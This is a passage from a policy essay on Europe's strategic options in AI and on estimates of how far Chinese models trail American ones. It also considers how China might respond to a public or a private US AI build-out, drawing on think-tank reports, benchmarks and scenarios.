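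Another route is to back companies. SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, coordinates Next Frontier AI, a competition to create three European frontier laboratories. According to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*, SPRIND attributes Europe's failure both to a shortage of money and to a lack of the computing, engineering and legal support that researchers need to turn good ideas into a working laboratory. France, Germany and the European Commission have planned their own non-profit laboratory, which had the backing of 30 leading researchers by January, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) goes further. It calls for one large centre with long-term public funding and warns against diluting the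 CERN model.

Much richer organisations have tried to catch up and failed. Pieter Garicano and Simon Grimm (2026), in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, point out that Meta spends more on chips than Germany does on defence and is still behind. They also cite Quaero, a search engine that France and Germany began in 2005 to rival Google. The two countries fell out, Germany started its own project, and both efforts had ended by 2013.

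The best reply is that a European laboratory should take a different approach from Meta's. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reports that the non-profit laboratory's early priorities include robotics and "world models", which learn how the physical environment behaves. If this approach worked better than today's language models, Europe's weakness in language models would matter less. But if Zuckerberg is right that rivals adopt innovations within months, Europe would have very little time to profit from a breakthrough.

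Garicano and Grimm also doubt that Europe needs the insurance. Early reports suggested that Washington wanted to shut down Fable for everyone and used export controls as the easiest way to do so. Garicano and Grimm expect later restrictions to be more precise. They think heavy European use would make a cut-off less likely, because American companies would lobby to keep their customers, as Nvidia has lobbied to sell chips to China.

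Nvidia's experience is only mildly reassuring, since the administration has loosened some chip controls but tightened others. More precise restrictions could also be worse for Europe, because they might affect only foreigners. The June order inconvenienced Americans, who could complain to their own government.

The people who made the case for a CERN for AI now expect less of it. *AI Preparedness*, from CFG, the think tank that published the 2024 report, says Europe is unlikely to match the best American and Chinese laboratories. It still calls for a CERN for AI, but mainly for safety research, neglected methods and problems such as climate and disease. In Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, Daan Juijn said Europe should assume that "by default, we have lost that competition" in large language models, though he would still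 fund some long shots.

### The Europe 2031 scenario

Juijn and Alex Petropoulos helped write both the 2024 report and Europe 2031, a story published on 11 June 2026 about what may happen if Europe carries on as it is. Its main characters are a European Commission official who can't get her superiors to take AI seriously and a founder who leaves for Silicon Valley.

Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) describes a scenario in which criminals use a powerful open-source model for a wave of ransomware attacks in 2027. Organisations that have switched to European AI suffer most, because their defences are well behind the frontier. In 2029, a shortage of computing power leads Washington to ration frontier AI by country. Most of Europe is placed in a lower tier, and EU governments can't agree on trade retaliation. The leading American AI company then buys struggling European carmakers and turns their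 plants into robot factories. In 2031, Washington demands control of ASML, and Europe has to choose between becoming an American protectorate, siding with China and declining alone.

One proposal is for Europe to build data centres with American partners in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI, expand in robotics and form a coalition of middle powers. It reflects a fear of dependence, but also a fear that Europe will settle for inferior substitutes, and it does not recommend a European rival to ChatGPT.

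Europe 2031 (2026) describes its story as "not meant to be a prediction". A scenario can show that a series of events is conceivable and that each could lead to the next, but not how likely they are, and a detailed story often feels more likely than it is. If this one had five turning points, each with a 60 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the ending would be about 8 percent. Europe 2031 also aims to "shake the continent into action", which favours alarming events. The group behind it took no money from the AI industry, though some members have invested in European AI companies.

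The order to Anthropic came two days after the story's publication. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, noted that no such block occurs in the story until 2029. The order supports the story's general point that Washington can cut off access with little warning, but it is weak evidence for the rest of the plot. The real block also shut out Americans and ended when the government changed its mind, whereas the fictional one is a lasting response to scarcity.

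Schaefer also interviewed critics of this advice. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, said that spending public money on data centres with American companies would give Europe "a false sense of security". Juijn replied that few European companies can build at that scale, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American-owned centres on its own soil. Doing so would also cut off any European customers who relied on them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute objected on safety grounds to copying the American model of huge, autonomous systems.

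### Adopting first

The economist Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo argued in *The smart second mover* (July 2025) that Europe had lost the race to the frontier and should stop trying to win it. They doubted that the companies making the models would earn most of the profit, because if several suppliers offered similar models at falling prices, the money would go to whoever used them best. They drew a historical comparison similar to Ding's, noting that Germany and the United States prospered in the nineteenth century by applying technology that Britain had invented.

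They would loosen rules that slow adoption and pool data from factories and hospitals. They would require developers to let customers switch easily between models, so that European industry does not end up like European hotels, which pay a booking platform as much as 30 percent of the bill. Their more hopeful example is Spotify, which built a global business on phones whose software Apple and Google control. *The Smart Second Mover, Part II* adds that public spending on health, defence and education could create demand for companies that adapt AI to particular jobs.

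Calcara (2026), a researcher in Brussels, likewise thinks value is moving from frontier models to applications. He would have Europe start with healthcare, where it has universal health systems and good data, and secure scarce parts such as memory chips through partners like South Korea. About 20 percent of European firms used AI in 2025, up from 7 or 8 percent in 2021. But he says most of these firms are stuck in pilot projects, so Europe is not yet winning at adoption either.

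The argument about profits has weakened. In April, Calcara wrote that many analysts thought frontier progress was becoming more incremental, but by September Amodei was warning that progress had sped up. Garicano and Grimm found an older Claude model painful to use after Fable, and they note that in law, finance and business a small advantage can bring a huge reward. If so, customers will pay a great deal for the best model, and its maker will keep more of the profit. That doesn't help the case for a European model, because a second-best one would earn very little. Mistral's reported revenue was less than 1 percent of Anthropic's. Adopting foreign AI may still be Europe's best way to get richer, but it would also make Europe more dependent.

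Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) argue in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, published by Lawfare, that adoption alone leaves Europe dependent, with no fallback in a crisis. They consider full sovereignty unaffordable and propose a middle course called "AI latency", in which Europe would be able to produce a "good enough" model if it lost access to the best ones. They compare this to Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has the industry, expertise and plutonium to make them fairly quickly.

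A group of willing countries would run a permanent laboratory to adapt open-weight models, as Singapore does in its SEA-LION programme. They would share data and computing, and their government departments would practise switching from one model to another. The members would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, much as NATO members agree in Article 5 to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

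Latency is harder to maintain in AI than in nuclear weapons. Plutonium keeps for decades, but a fallback model could be out of date within months, so the laboratory would have to keep replacing it. Europe could keep any open weights it had already downloaded but could not count on American or Chinese companies to release new ones. A model good enough for office work may also be useless for cyber defence, where it has to match whatever the attackers are using. Even so, latency would cost far less than a frontier laboratory, and the engineers who maintained it would be useful in normal times.

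### Joining with other middle powers

Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) proposes that Europe lead a coalition with countries such as Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom to offer the world AI with stronger democratic safeguards. A "stack" is everything AI depends on, from minerals and chips to data centres, models and applications. Europe would need partners because, according to the article, no country, not even the United States, can control the whole stack.

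The article acknowledges that it is hard to say why these countries should align with Europe when the United States and China have better AI. It also expresses hope that the United States will join. If the United States did, American companies would supply many of the most valuable parts, and the members would have a broader partnership with the United States rather than much of an alternative to it.

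A year later, the Brookings paper on middle powers made a more modest proposal. Its "modular sovereignty" means having enough capacity and choice at important layers of the AI stack that no single supplier can dictate terms. Europe, Japan and South Korea would keep using American technology, and Chinese open-weight models where that was safe. They would concentrate on AI for places such as hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers care who controls a system and under which country's law. Their governments would also commit to buying from one another's companies. The paper's example to follow is Airbus, which had its own balance sheet, binding orders and responsibility for delivering aircraft. Its cautionary example is Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the large American providers.

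CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) compares countries by how tightly the state controls AI and how concentrated private power over it is. It argues that Washington is moving towards the Chinese model, in which companies serve the state's aims. It proposes that the EU instead form a "credible countermodel" with the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Singapore and others, combining moderate regulation with competition policy that spreads power among more companies. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the contents. The plan's weakness is that competition law can restrain companies that want to sell in Europe but can't compel them to sell there. Juijn told Science|Business that if computing power becomes very scarce, American providers will have little incentive to keep serving Europeans.

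A larger coalition would not necessarily be stronger. Garicano and Grimm point out that eastern European countries need American troops to deter Russia and might give in to pressure from Washington. There are already signs of such pressure. The EU, Japan and South Korea have all signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter stating that signatories can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a middle-power coalition. It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter.

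Europe 2031 suggests starting with a small group made up of the Netherlands, Germany and France, with partners such as Norway, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Even a small group would have to decide whether to use its bargaining power. Europe 2031 argues for gaining leverage, even if that requires "ugly trade-offs". Brookings says members should not use their chip-making equipment and memory chips to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. A bloc that followed Brookings' advice could make its members harder to bully, but it would probably win fewer concessions.

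### Four meanings of "third alternative"

A third alternative can be an equal competitor, a fallback or a bargaining bloc, but it can also be a different kind of AI. In *Europe's second chance on AI*, Candelon, Evgeniou and Ramge (2026) expect the next wave of AI to centre less on chatbots and more on intelligence built into machinery, which would suit Europe's industrial strengths. But China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Europe would face a strong competitor there too. Juijn and colleagues instead had in mind AI that is more trustworthy than what companies make.

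Evidence that Europe has achieved one of these aims may say little about the others, so each needs its own test:

| Meaning | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Equal competitor | A laboratory under European control keeps its lag behind the best American models no longer than China's, through several releases |
| Fallback | After a sudden cut-off, essential services can switch within weeks to a model that does the job, on hardware no foreign government can turn off |
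| Bargaining bloc | Members stick together under American or Chinese pressure and get terms that none had obtained alone |
| Different kind of AI | Customers choose it over American and Chinese systems for its reliability, safety or legal control, and keep doing so as general models improve |

Governments could test a fallback now with a drill in which a ministry or hospital goes without American models for a week. A bloc can prove itself only in a real dispute, not by signing a declaration. Government contracts may help a different kind of AI get started, but they show little about its quality unless customers stay once they are free to leave.

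### What each would mean for a slowdown

An equal competitor could make the race more dangerous. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding a third bitter enemy to a race between two raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. With half as much enmity, the chance rises from zero to 33 percent. Europe is not a bitter enemy of the United States, and a laboratory far behind the leaders would make less difference than the model implies. But any pause would need Europe's agreement too. Juijn and colleagues hoped a public laboratory would instead start a "race to the top" by setting higher standards of openness. Competitors would feel that pressure only if the laboratory's models were good enough to take their customers.

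Adopters could cope with a pause fairly easily, because they could keep using existing models and would have time to get beyond pilot projects. But Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo also want fierce competition among model developers, which is a large part of why it is hard for any company to slow down. A deal to limit dangerous AI might also stop companies from releasing their best models openly, which could weaken a fallback built on open weights. In the Europe 2031 story, both superpowers ban open-source frontier models after the ransomware attacks, and Europe becomes more dependent than ever.

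A coalition has the best chance of helping. Europe 2031 says that mediating between the United States and China might be the coalition's most important role. CFG suggests that Europe could also check whether both sides were keeping an agreement, for example by tracking chips and keeping training records that nobody can secretly alter. Neither superpower would trust the other to do this. Beijing might not trust Europe either, because many of the coalition's likely members are American allies and have signed Pax Silica.

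The coalition would also have to want a slowdown. The two Brookings papers and CERRE's are about choice, markets and bargaining power, and none makes a pause the coalition's purpose. Europe 2031 says members could use their leverage either to secure access to frontier AI or to demand safer models. Washington could give them that access to frontier AI by selling them more of the latest models, without slowing down.

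## How far ahead the United States is, and why

The plans described so far rest on different guesses about the American lead. Zuckerberg thinks a one-month delay could put it at risk, Amodei wants to spend several months of it on safety, and a European fallback built on Chinese open weights would trail the United States by roughly as much as China does. Most published estimates put China three to ten months behind. They differ partly because they measure different things, and public tests probably understate the lead.

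### Measures of the lag

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap between American and Chinese models. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score for each model. For every day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, then 14 months old. The data end in December 2025, when the lag was about eight months because no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

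The newest estimate of the gap is much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the models that were publicly available on 3 December 2026, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison of hacking ability alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), gives the gap as a percentage rather than a length of time.

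| Measure | Period or date | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4 months on average |
| Stanford, reported by Caixin Global | April 2026 | Best Chinese and best American | 2.7 percent |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4 to 7 months |
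| Barry, hacking | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, many benchmarks | 3 December 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 3 months |

Other testers have found similar results for individual models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. AISI had tested GLM-5.2 by July. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete cyberattacks by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on China, but Barry found a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3.

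### Why the figures differ

Four of the six measures in the table compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI says the two gaps are very similar, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the American ones are closed. One exception is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which is available only through the company's service. If a closed Chinese model were ahead of Kimi, Raschka's method would exclude it and overstate China's lag.

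The lag also depends on the date it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind on 23 October, when customers could first use it, 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights, and 93 days behind in December. On 23 October it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' other main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 on 53, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models by early December.

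Extrapolating from the months when the gap narrowed could easily have given the wrong answer. In *Prediction*, a blog post from the AI company Doubleword, Dborin extended one such trend line and projected that the gap would close on 3 December 2026, the same day Raschka found a lag of 93 days. Dborin doubted this result because the average lag across 18 separate tests was just under five months and was not shrinking.

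The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests. Developers can train on published benchmark questions, either deliberately or because the questions have found their way into the training data, but they can't train on questions that testers keep secret. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models were four to six months behind closed ones on the public tests but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. This suggests that public scores overstate the abilities of open models more than those of closed models. It doesn't prove that only Chinese developers train for tests, since American companies can do so too.

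Odd tests are also useful, because few companies would bother to prepare for them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which AI systems reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind.

Old tests can also hide a lead, because once most good models answer nearly everything correctly, the leader has little room to score higher. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore uses different benchmarks for each generation of models and sets the best result in each generation at 100. On this scale, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 against 95.5. But by then OpenAI already had o1, a newer model that worked through problems at length before answering.

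Stanford's 2.7 percent gap is the hardest figure to interpret, because a small difference in scores can correspond to a long time if scores rise slowly. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model at the end of 2025 scored less than 6 percent below the best American one but was about eight months behind. Single scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Qwen3-Max a score of 145, with a margin of error from 140 to 153. The low end would put it behind OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, and the high end would put it ahead of GPT-5.2, from that December.

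### Models the public cannot test

All these comparisons leave out private models, and Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic at first let only selected defenders use Mythos Preview, so that they could repair software before attackers had anything similar. The company was also reportedly holding its next model until January. If an American company keeps its best model private for two months and its Chinese rivals release theirs at once, the real lag is two months longer than the public one. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but outsiders don't know how good they are.

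Progress inside at least one American company has sped up. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Over 11 weeks, METR examined results from released and unreleased models and data on computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current speed-up, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

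The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Many of the tasks had clear right answers, unlike much real work. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster. Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

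Public evidence also fits METR's finding. Fable 5.1, released at the start of September, scored 166 on Epoch AI's index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, Fable 5.2 had scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At the usual pace since late 2024, about 14 points a year, that gain would have taken about seven months. This is only one pair of models, though, and new releases always bring jumps.

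When progress is faster, each month of lag represents a larger gap in capability. If the American frontier rises by 14 points a year, a Chinese model eight points behind is seven months behind. If the frontier rises by 28 points a year, the same model is only three and a half months behind, even though the gap in capability is the same. Some of the fall from seven months to three may be due to faster American progress. And if Chinese developers don't get a similar boost from their own AI, the gap in capability will start to widen. Zhipu's trial in September suggests they have begun to look for such a boost.

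### Compute and capital

JPMorganChase calls hardware the clearest American advantage. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. They also find that new capacity doubles every nine months. At that rate, China would need about two years to match America's current compute. This somewhat overstates China's disadvantage, since Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and smuggle them in, but two years is far longer than any estimate of China's lag in models.

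Extra compute speeds up research and also lets a company serve more customers, whose fees pay for more chips. *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes the long-run contest between open and closed models as more about economics than ability, because revenue attracts investment. It also predicts that closed laboratories will pull ahead where they can keep training a model on feedback from its users.

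American companies have much more money as well. Private AI investment in the United States came to $285.9 billion in Stanford's latest count. The four biggest American spenders planned an average of over $160 billion each for 2026, about nine times the yearly rate of Alibaba's original three-year plan. Such spending doesn't guarantee better models, as Meta's record shows. If results depended on compute alone, China would be about two years behind, but other factors have cut the gap to less than a year.

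### The distillation dispute

The US government's preferred explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

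Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China catch up. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Chhabra's estimate implies that copying has advanced China by six to nine months, but he has not shown how he separated its effect from that of other factors.

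Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 only 52 days after Fable's release, which left Moonshot little time to collect Fable's answers, train on them and test the result. Copying can bring a model close to the original, but it does not easily explain why Kimi scored higher than Fable on one index. Moonshot could have trained on answers from older Claude models, or from several companies' models at once. Even so, the case makes it hard to believe that Chinese developers are adding little of their own. Copying fits the evidence better as one large factor among several in Chinese developers' progress than as the main reason for it.

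### Engineering, published research and electricity

Epoch AI's figures show that a good Chinese model can need far less compute than its American rivals. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about one sixteenth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, released three months earlier, and Kimi scored about five points lower. xAI's Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as Kimi and scored only two points higher. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and distillation also saves compute, so the comparison doesn't measure engineering skill alone.

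The savings sometimes reach customers. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests. The price advantage is less clear nearer the frontier. Moonshot charges the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol, but half as much as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5.

Published research and open weights spread good ideas both within and between countries. Chinese researchers can read American papers, and Americans can read Chinese ones, which now make up 41 percent of the top papers in Stanford's count. Open weights let Chinese developers build on one another's work, and Americans can build on it too. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor, for example, built its own model on a Chinese one. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest that it still has valuable secrets, and the less American companies publish about their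 methods, the less their rivals can learn from published research.

Electricity is the one physical input in which China has the advantage, generating more than twice as much as the United States. For now the benefit is limited because extra electricity can't make up for missing chips, though it does make inferior chips more usable. If Chinese processors need twice the power for the same work, a country with spare electricity can run more of them despite the extra power they use. Electricity would become a bigger advantage if China solved its chip shortage while American companies were still waiting for grid connections.

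### Chip controls as a test case

Export controls are the main way the US government tries to preserve its advantage in compute. The effect of the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres will depend on how officials interpret the word "significant" and how often they refuse licences. The rule can't have affected the models in the table above, because developers trained them before it existed.

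The H200 is a partial exception to the controls. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s to China in the quarter to late October, or about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. The H200 has the same processing power as an H100 but more memory, so the quarter's sales would supply about a twentieth of the capacity of Colossus 2. China bought surprisingly few chips for a country short of them, but Beijing had discouraged purchases to protect its own manufacturers, and Chinese companies could still rent better chips abroad. The low sales therefore don't show that Chinese developers have all the compute they want.

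Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market can grow without any increase in production, so its growth doesn't by itself show that the controls have backfired, though some people cite it as evidence. If Chinese factories sell ten chips and foreign companies sell 90, the Chinese share is 10 percent. If the controls then cut foreign sales to 15, the Chinese share rises to 40 percent, but the country gets only 25 chips instead of 100. Chinese production has certainly grown, but market share doesn't show by how much, or how well the chips perform.

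Whether the controls have slowed Chinese models is just as hard to establish. Epoch AI's comparison begins in January 2023, three months after the controls did, so it doesn't cover any period before them. The lag has shrunk since May 2024 with the controls in force, so they did not stop China from catching up, but we don't know what would have happened without them. The controls also had large gaps. Nvidia designed the H800 to fall just within the 2022 limits and sold it in China until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on those chips. Chinese developers later got around the controls through smuggling and foreign data centres. There is therefore fairly good evidence that leaky controls don't keep China far behind, but very little evidence about whether strict ones would.

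The November rule may provide some evidence on whether controls work. If Washington enforces it and Chinese models released in late 2027 are further behind American ones than today's are, Anthropic's case for controls will look stronger. If the lag stays the same despite enforcement, engineering and Chinese-made chips will have proved good enough substitutes. A crackdown on distillation at the same time would make the result harder to interpret, because either measure could have caused a longer lag.

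Controls can also slow China now but make it more self-reliant later. The chip shortage gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers they would otherwise have avoided, and those sales help fund better chips. This trade-off may favor the United States if AI reaches a decisive point within two or three years, but it looks much worse if the contest lasts for decades, as Ding's account of how technologies spread would suggest.

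### A range of three to ten months

In early December 2026, China was probably between three and ten months behind the United States. The lag was three months if public benchmarks are a fair guide to ability, the best open-weight model is also the best Chinese one, and American companies have nothing much better in private. If private tests are a better guide than public benchmarks, it was ten. Barry found a lag of six or seven months in hacking, and adding about three months for unreleased American models brings that to about nine or ten.

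Training for benchmarks and keeping models private both make the lag look smaller in public figures than it is, so the upper half of the range is more likely. Chhabra's estimate of six to nine months falls there. The range would be different for other skills, and a single release could shift it by weeks. It measures the lag, not how long catching up would take.

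## How China might respond to a public or a private American build-out

Estimates of the American lead are based on China's present speed. If the United States built faster, China might also speed up, try to slow the Americans down or offer a deal. Its choice could depend on whether companies or the American government ran the effort. Nobody has observed a government crash programme to build AGI in either country, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from China's reaction to chip controls and American spending, from role-playing exercises and from the Cold War.

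### The build-out under way and the one on paper

The private build-out is already under way. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Much of this spending goes on data centres. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from a forecast of about $640 billion in January. Microsoft cut its plans by $5 billion in October, but only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also found strong demand for AI in that month's results.

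The public build-out is a proposal from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024, its *2024 Report to Congress*, approved by all 12 members, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI before China. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would also give AI supplies a "DX rating", its highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* objected that the commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence".

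Companies would do much of the work in the commission's version too. A public project would mainly add a single goal, greater secrecy and the legal power to put AI ahead of other industries. Money would matter less, because the four technology companies now spend roughly every two weeks what the original Manhattan Project cost in total (about $2 billion, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's money).

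The nearest thing to a public project so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. His order (Federal Register, 2025) called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but Scientific American noted that it set no defined budget. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the aim is to double the productivity of science within a decade, not to build AGI. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that several agencies are contributing. The $5 billion equals a little over two days of the four companies' recent spending.

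The Genesis Mission has 297 projects in the first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which follows the administration in using "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have given the mission AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026).

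Other deals also tie private companies to the American government. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and a month later the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Beijing can direct its own companies, and may assume that Washington can do the same. If so, Chinese officials may see less difference between a public and a private build-out than Americans do.

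The difference could still affect each of China's possible responses:

| China's response | To a private build-out | To a public project |
|---|---|---|
| Match the spending | Chinese companies pay for most of it | The state has more reason to pay |
| Centralise its laboratories | Tempting already | More likely, but brings China less close to parity |
| Speed up domestic chips | Happening already | Probably faster, especially if export controls tighten |
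| Steal secrets | Easier | Harder, but worth more effort |
| Release open weights | Can cut American companies' revenue | Has little effect on public funding |
| Threaten or carry out sabotage | Many targets with unclear aims | One target with a clearer aim |
| Offer to negotiate | Washington must first bind its companies | Washington already controls the project |

### Spending and centralisation

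China could not match American spending soon. Since January, the four American companies have raised their 2026 spending forecasts by more than Alibaba originally planned to spend on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The shortage of advanced chips would also limit what extra money could buy. If the Chinese government wanted quick results, it would probably do better to pool the chips China already had.

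A simple example shows what pooling might achieve. Suppose six American companies share 72 units of compute equally and five Chinese companies share 10, in line with the two countries' shares of the world's AI compute. The table compares the largest project in each country:

| | Six American companies | One American project |
|---|---|---|
| Five Chinese companies | 12 against 2 | 72 against 2 |
| One Chinese project | 12 against 10 | 72 against 10 |

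If China pooled its compute, it would have almost as much as any one American company, but a pooled American project would still have seven times as much as a pooled Chinese one. China therefore has a good reason to centralise even if the American build-out stays private. It has not visibly done so, which is some evidence that its government is not racing for AGI. Other possible reasons are that companies use much of their compute to serve customers, and that it would be hard to combine different kinds of chips in data centres far apart.

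Competition has also served China well. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin writes that neither the American nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. A central project might have left less room for such a company. Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, adds that the state can still direct Chinese companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. An American Manhattan Project for AI might convince the Chinese state that those interests were at stake.

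Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, gives arguments on both sides. Pooling Western compute could speed up American progress and extend the American lead over China. But China might centralise in response, perhaps more efficiently, which could leave the lead unchanged or shrink it. A single American project might also move more slowly because of bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas.

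Forethought tentatively guesses that centralisation would intensify the race with China. This could be wrong if China lacked the compute to respond, which current figures make more plausible than it was in 2024. But a country with few chips can still try harder to steal secrets or obstruct its rival, so a compute shortage would not necessarily make the contest calmer. Forethought also opposes centralisation because a single project would give very few people too much power.

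### Domestic chips and China's record since 2022

China's conduct since the 2022 chip controls is the best evidence of how it responds to American government pressure. In 2023, it retaliated by barring operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory-chip maker, and by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In May 2024, it created a third national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). When Washington later allowed sales of the H200 chip, Chinese companies needed their own government's approval to buy it. Graylin says Beijing has also pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them.

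China has responded more mildly to American companies' spending. Chinese companies raised their own budgets, made their models more efficient and released open weights, and the government promoted the use of AI across industry. There has been no sign of a national crash programme for AGI.

Beijing therefore seems to react more strongly to hostile acts by the American government than to spending by American companies, which suggests that a public project would provoke a stronger response than a private one. But the comparison is imperfect, because the chip controls restricted China's access to chips and a public project would not necessarily do so. The spending surge also took place while the controls were in force, so it is hard to tell which of the two prompted a given Chinese policy. A public project would probably come with tighter controls, and China might react more to those than to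 the project itself.

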